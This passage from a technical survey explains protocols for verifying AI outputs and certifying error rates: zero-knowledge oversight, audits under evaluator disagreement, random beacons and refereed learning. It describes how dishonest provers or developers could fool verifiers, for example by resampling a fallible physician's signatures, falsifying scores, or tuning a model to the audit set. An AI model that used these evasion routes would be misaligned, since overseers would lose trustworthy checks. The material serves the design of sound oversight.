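Zhang and colleagues use matrix multiplication to show when several small checks are better than one large one. They model a person's reliability as depending on effort, expertise and the mental load of each check. With the loads they assume, five random checks meet their targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. Different loads could change this result, and dividing a task into parts can cause new mistakes. In an earlier experiment they cite, each person judged only one step of an argument. They caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

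Persistent errors can also invalidate the guarantee. If the organiser never notices conflicts caused by time zones, a schedule with only those conflicts passes every check.

The experiments, including the earlier runs by Sedoc and colleagues, use only models, so they don't test the guarantees with people. The new experiments are two stress tests in which the prover was instructed to defend a wrong answer. The verifier rejected most of these defences, which is encouraging but much weaker than a limit that holds for every false claim and every strategy.

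### Judgements about confidential data

Sometimes the verifier must not see the data that the judgement is about. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. Whether the conclusion is right depends on a physician's judgement. The employer wants to know that it is right but should not see the records.

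They prove that no protocol can do this for every computation that uses an oracle, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation itself would take. Their proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and the label of that row is the secret. A cheating prover can pick any row, pretend that the oracle returned zeros for it, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the real oracle about that row, which requires knowing its label. A verifier that can catch cheats therefore also learns the secrets of honest provers. The result extends to debate.

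Signatures can avoid this problem. The physician answers each question about the records and signs the question and answer together. The AI system then proves in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers that lead to the stated conclusion. The employer can check this proof quickly without seeing the records or consulting the physician. The protocol works for every computation with an oracle, requires no honest opponent or robust computation, and relies only on collision-resistant hash functions. The employer must trust the physician to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key private.

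Chiesa and colleagues define a correct conclusion as the one that follows from the oracle's answers. If the physician signs a mistaken answer, the protocol treats it as correct. Because the computation doesn't have to be robust, one such mistake may reverse the conclusion. Adding robustness would help, and the computation would have to tolerate only the physician's own mistakes, because the signatures prevent the prover from changing any answers. If those mistakes are limited to 2%, a tolerance of 2% would be enough, compared with 3% or 6% in the drug review.

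The model also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, which a physician may not do. Suppose a physician who should say "unfit" mistakenly says "fit" 5% of the time, independently each time. A prover that asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one signed "fit", and it can leave the other answers out of its proof. The employer cannot detect this, because the proof hides the questions as well as the answers. The physician could prevent it by recording past questions and returning the first signed answer whenever the prover repeats one.

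## How can a claimed error rate be certified when two evaluators disagree?

The medicines developer may want to certify all the agent's answers at once, for example by claiming that at most 2% are harmful. An auditor can check such a claim by scoring far fewer answers than the developer did, provided the two score answers in nearly the same way. If they often disagree, an honest developer may look dishonest, and a dishonest one can blame every mismatch on a difference of opinion. The best-developed protocol fails once their average disagreement reaches half the error the auditor wants to detect.

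### When both sides use the same evaluator

In the protocols of Couteau and colleagues, an evaluator gives each answer a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The evaluator may be a program, a judge model or a person following written instructions. The developer makes a claim about the average score over all the questions the agent might receive. If every score is 0 or 1, this average is the share of harmful answers. Many other claims are also about averages. Accuracy is a single average, and comparing the harm rates of two groups of patients requires four such averages.

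The protocol should accept a claim that lies within $\varepsilon_c$ of the true average and reject one that is off by more than $\varepsilon_f$. The work required depends on the gap $g=\varepsilon_f-\varepsilon_c$. If honest claims are exact, $g$ is the error that the auditor wants to detect.

Suppose $g = 0.10$ and both parties use the same evaluator. An auditor working alone would have to score about 740 answers to be right 95% of the time, by Hoeffding's inequality. With the developer's help, a simple spot check takes less work:

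1. The auditor draws about 3,000 random questions and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer scores the agent's answers and returns every score.
3. The auditor confirms that their average is close to the claim, then scores a few randomly chosen answers and rejects if any score differs.

If the claim is false, the sample's true average will almost certainly be far from the claimed value, so the developer has to falsify some scores to support the claim. With the margins that Couteau and colleagues use, that means at least 2.5% of the scores, and an auditor who checks about 120 at random has a 95% chance of finding a false one. In general, the developer's work grows with $1/g^2$ and the auditor's only with $1/g$.

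### From a claimed total to a single answer

When the evaluators disagree, the auditor cannot reject at the first difference. Couteau and colleagues handle this case with a protocol that starts from a total:

1. The auditor sends a random sample of questions.
2. The developer scores the answers with its own evaluator and reports the total. The auditor rejects if the average is too far from the claim.
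3. The auditor secretly picks one answer at random. The developer splits the sample into two halves and states a total for each, and the two must add up to the reported total.
4. The auditor reveals which half contains the chosen answer. The developer splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one answer is left, with one claimed score.
5. The auditor scores this answer with its own evaluator and compares the two scores.
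6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 with new random answers. The auditor accepts if it records a mismatch in at most a share $g/2$ of the comparisons.

Suppose the auditor would call four of eight sampled answers harmful, but the developer reports a total of one. At each split, the developer has to state the totals for both halves before it learns which half the auditor will follow. Whatever totals it states, the eight scores at the ends of the possible paths add up to one. The auditor's scores add up to four, so at least three of the eight must differ, and a random path ends at one of these differences with probability at least 3/8. Spreading the lies differently each time does not lower this probability. A sample of 100,000 answers needs only 17 splits per path.

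In step 5, the auditor compares the two scores by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and recording a mismatch if it falls between them. The probability of a mismatch therefore equals the difference between the scores, so small differences rarely produce one. For example, scores of 0.3 and 0.5 produce a mismatch 20% of the time.

### What disagreement costs

Suppose the two evaluators may disagree completely on a share $r$ of cases and by at most $c$ on the rest. Their average disagreement is then at most

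$$\kappa = r+(1-r)c.$$

An honest developer produces mismatches at a rate of up to $\kappa$. A false claim is off by more than $g$ according to the developer's evaluator, but the auditor's average may be closer to the claim by as much as $\kappa$, so the auditor can count on a mismatch rate of only $g-\kappa$. The usable gap between honest and dishonest developers therefore shrinks from $g$ to

$$(g-\kappa)-\kappa = g-2\kappa.$$

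With $g=0.10$, $r=0.02$ and $c=0.01$, $\kappa$ is 0.0298. Apart from sampling error, honest developers cause mismatches in at most about 3% of comparisons and dishonest ones in at least about 7%, which leaves a usable gap, $g-2\kappa$, of about 0.040. The developer's work grows with $1/(g-2\kappa)^2$ and the auditor's with $g/(g-2\kappa)^2$. The table leaves out the constant factors.

| Average disagreement $\kappa$ | Usable gap | Developer's evaluations | Auditor's evaluations |
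|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.010 | 0.080 | 156 | 16 |
| 0.0298 | 0.040 | 613 | 61 |
| 0.040 | 0.020 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 0.050 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The published formulas have large constants. For error probabilities of at most 5%, they require about 107,000 evaluations by the developer and 8,100 by the auditor in the third row. An auditor that ignored the developer's scores and compared its own average with the claim would need only about 4,500. By these formulas, the protocol saves the auditor work only if $g$ is below about 0.056. A tighter analysis might reduce the constants, but there is currently little reason to use the protocol for a gap of 0.10.

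Couteau and colleagues also describe a variant in which the auditor records a mismatch only for differences larger than $c$. It helps most when the evaluators differ slightly on nearly everything. With $r=0$, $c=0.1$ and a usable gap of 0.01, the auditor needs 100 evaluations instead of about 2,100, again ignoring constants.

A gap of 0.10 is also far too wide for a claim about harm. If a developer claims that 2% of answers are harmful and passes the audit, the auditor has ruled out only rates above 12%. To rule out rates above 3%, $g$ must be 0.01, so the evaluators' average disagreement must be below half a percentage point. Few judges of AI outputs agree that closely. In *TeamBench*, the verifiers' verdicts differed from the test script's on 404 of 1,083 submissions, or 37%. With that much disagreement, $g$ would have to exceed about 0.75.

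The developer's help also matters less for rates near zero, which are easier to estimate. An auditor working alone can distinguish 2% from 3% using about 2,600 evaluations, with about a 5% chance of error in each direction. If both parties used the same evaluator, the spot check would reduce this to about 1,200 evaluations, but by the general formula the developer would need to score nearly 300,000 answers. The auditor hardly needs help to check a claim that no answers are harmful, because about 300 harmless answers in a row rule out a rate above 1%, just as for a verifier's false-accept rate.

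The protocol does not measure $r$ and $c$, so somebody must justify them separately. It also certifies the average according to the developer's evaluator, not the auditor's. A relying party who prefers the auditor's evaluator must allow for a further difference of up to $\kappa$.

### What no protocol can achieve

When scores are 0 or 1, no protocol can avoid the condition on $\kappa$. Suppose 5% of answers mention an unapproved use of a drug and another 5% omit a rare side effect. The auditor's evaluator counts only the omissions as harmful. A strict evaluator would count both kinds, giving a rate of 10%, and a lenient one would count neither, giving a rate of 0%. Each disagrees with the auditor's evaluator on 5% of answers. A developer committed to the strict evaluator could claim 0% and answer every question as the lenient one would. However many answers the auditor scored, it would see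 exactly what it sees from an honest developer with the lenient evaluator, so no protocol can work here with a gap below 0.10. For graded scores, Couteau and colleagues prove the task impossible when $g$ is below $2(\kappa-rc)$, which leaves a narrow range undecided. In the example with $\kappa = 0.0298$, that range runs from 0.0592 to 0.0596.

They also prove several limits on cost, which apply even when the evaluators agree:

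- The auditor must evaluate a number of answers proportional to $1/g$. With fewer, it would probably miss every answer that a cheat had falsified.
- The two parties together must evaluate a number proportional to $1/g^2$, because otherwise even an honest developer could not know the rate accurately enough.
- If the questions come from real users and the rate isn't close to 0 or 1, the auditor must collect a number of fresh questions proportional to $1/g^2$. A cheat can imitate an honest developer whose users ask different questions, and only the auditor's own sample can expose the difference.
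- An honest developer must sometimes fail, unless the two parties together evaluate a constant share of all cases. A random sample is occasionally unrepresentative.

The third limit concerns averages. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) shows that a constant number of samples can be enough for some other claims about a distribution if the task is defined slightly differently.

### One audit set for many auditors

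If a program generates the questions, the developer can do its share of the work once and any number of auditors can check it. The program turns a random number, called a seed, into a question, so anyone with the same seeds gets the same questions. A developer who could choose the seeds would try many sets and keep the one on which its agent did best. Couteau and colleagues prevent this with a random beacon, a public source of values that nobody can predict or steer:

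1. The developer fixes the agent, the question generator, the evaluation rules and the formula for deriving seeds.
2. Everyone waits for a future public value, such as the result of a named lottery draw.
3. The formula turns this value into seeds, and the seeds determine the audit set.
4. The developer runs the agent on the whole set once and stores the answers.
5. Each auditor reconstructs the set and scores a small number of the answers.

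Adding more criteria costs little. For $k$ rules fixed in advance, the set needs

$$m=\frac{8\ln(2k/\delta)}{g^2}$$

questions, where $\delta$ is the probability that the set is unrepresentative for any of them. With $g=0.10$ and $\delta=1\%$, that is about 4,200 questions for one rule and 6,600 for 20. However, a rule that needs human judgement still requires people to score all the answers again.

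As with other sampled checks, each auditor must keep its choice of answers secret until the developer has stated its scores. The auditors' error probabilities also add up, so 100 auditors who want a joint error of at most 1% must each aim for 0.01%.

When the questions come from real users, however, each auditor has to collect a fresh sample and send it to the developer, unless all the auditors trust one party to collect a shared set.

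### Synthetic questions and changed models

A certificate based on generated questions applies only to questions like those. Suppose the generator's distribution differs from that of real users by at most $\tau$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. Then an agent's harm rates on the two distributions can differ by up to $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 5%, an agent with a harm rate of 2% on generated questions could have a rate of 7% in use. The protocol does not measure $\tau$, and measuring it may take a large sample of real questions.

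The problem is worse for small groups. If a group makes up a share $\beta$ of the generated questions, its harm rate can differ by up to

$$\frac{2\tau}{\beta-\tau}.$$

If 10% of the questions come from pregnant patients and $\tau$ is only 1%, their real harm rate could be 22 percentage points higher than the measured rate. Generators also tend to represent minorities poorly, so a low $\tau$ is hardest to justify for small groups.

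Changing the model invalidates the certificate. A developer who can alter the model after the beacon's value appears can train it to do well on the audit set, and one who alters it after the audit may be serving users an unchecked model. Couteau and colleagues exclude both cases by assuming that the model stays fixed, and suggest cryptographic proofs as one way to enforce this. For example, the developer could commit to the model's weights before the draw, then use the proofs of model runs described earlier to show that the same weights produced the audited answers and the ones users receive.

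### Certifying a model by comparison

An auditor can estimate a model's error rate from a random sample, but a rate of 15% may be excellent or poor, depending on what other models achieve. PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, introduced in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020), tests whether a model is nearly as good as the best one in a given class. The developer has to prove that no model in the class does much better. For some classes, checking this takes far fewer examples than learning a good model would, but the paper also identifies a class for which it takes almost as many. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no functions if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. That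 result has little practical use because real developers don't.

PAC verification does not assume that the labels are right, and the same question may have different labels at different times. But in the basic version, the developer and auditor draw their labels from the same source, and the model only has to agree with those labels. If the pharmacists who label the data always miss interactions that appear only in laboratory results, a model that misses them too will score well. The work on persistent random noise described in the previous section extends PAC verification to two separate noisy copies of the data.

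Refereed learning, like refereed delegation, relies on two competing provers, at least one of them honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies it to an auditor who must choose the better of two models. The motivating example is models that predict how proteins interact, where finding each correct answer requires an expensive laboratory experiment. The auditor sends sample questions to both provers, who report the two models' predictions and the correct answers. If the provers disagree, the auditor checks one disputed value and accepts the rest of the report from whichever prover got it right, so a single experiment is enough. A method with one prover needs about 100 experiments by the auditor to measure a model's error to within 0.01, ignoring constants.

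Two good models may differ on only one question in a million, so an ordinary random sample would probably miss every difference. In Canetti and colleagues' method, the provers help the auditor randomly sample only the questions on which the models differ. In the simplest setting, the auditor then picks a model whose error rate is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the better model's, for any chosen $\varepsilon>0$. But in the worst case, the provers' work grows exponentially with the length of the questions.

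This protocol assumes no label noise, meaning that every question has one correct answer and the auditor's check always finds it. As in a debate with a fallible judge, a dishonest prover who knew which experiments gave misleading results could win every dispute. If the two models were close in quality, this could make the auditor choose the worse one.

### Certificates that readers check on their own data

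A hospital may doubt that the developer's data resemble data from its own patients. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a method that lets each reader check a published result against their own data without contacting the developer. The method applies to algorithms that learn by querying averages, such as how often reports about a drug mention bleeding. Each query may depend on earlier answers. The developer publishes the final model and all the answers. The reader follows the algorithm to work out its queries, then tests whether each published answer is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the average in their own data.

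The reader needs much less data than the developer. An algorithm that keeps choosing new queries based on the same data can overfit that sample, so the number of examples it needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. Once the developer has published the answers, the queries are fixed before the reader looks at any data, so the number of examples the reader needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,600 examples are enough to estimate 10,000 averages to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, compared with about 1,700 for 100 averages.

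The tolerance also covers some label noise. If 1% of the reader's labels are wrong, no average moves by more than 0.01, wherever the errors fall. That uses a fifth of a 0.05 tolerance and leaves less room for sampling error. A reader who accepts the certificate knows that the algorithm could have reached this result on the reader's own data. Any systematic mistake in those data may therefore also affect the result.

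| Approach | What acceptance supports | Label noise allowed | Labelled examples the auditor or reader needs, constants aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couteau and colleagues | the average score is close to the claim, by the developer's evaluator | any disagreement on a share $r$ and up to $c$ elsewhere, if $2\kappa<g$ | $g/(g-2\kappa)^2$ |
| PAC verification | the model is nearly as good as the best in its class | any, if both sides draw labels from the same source | depends on the class |
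| Refereed learning | the chosen model is nearly as good as the better of two | none | 1 |
| Ngo and Kim | the algorithm could have produced this result on the reader's data | shifts in each average that fit within $\tau$ | $\log(k)/\tau^2$ for $k$ queries |

### From a rate to a single answer

Even a perfectly certified error rate does not show that any particular answer is safe. If an agent gives a million answers and 2% are harmful, the certificate does not identify which 20,000 those are.

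The error rate may not describe a particular person's risk. Suppose 4% of users ask about drugs that interact dangerously, and the agent gives harmful answers to half of them and to nobody else. The overall rate is 2%, but the man with the two medicines faces a 50% risk if his drugs are among the dangerous pairs. A separate certificate for such questions would be more useful to him, but collecting enough of them would take more work because they are rare, unless a generator can produce them directly.

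A certified error rate can still help the user interpret a pass from the fact checker, because the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often the agent's answers are good before checking. The user should use the highest error rate the audit did not rule out, which is 12% for a claim of 2% with a gap of 0.10. Even that rate does not apply if the developer generated many answers and chose which one to show the user.
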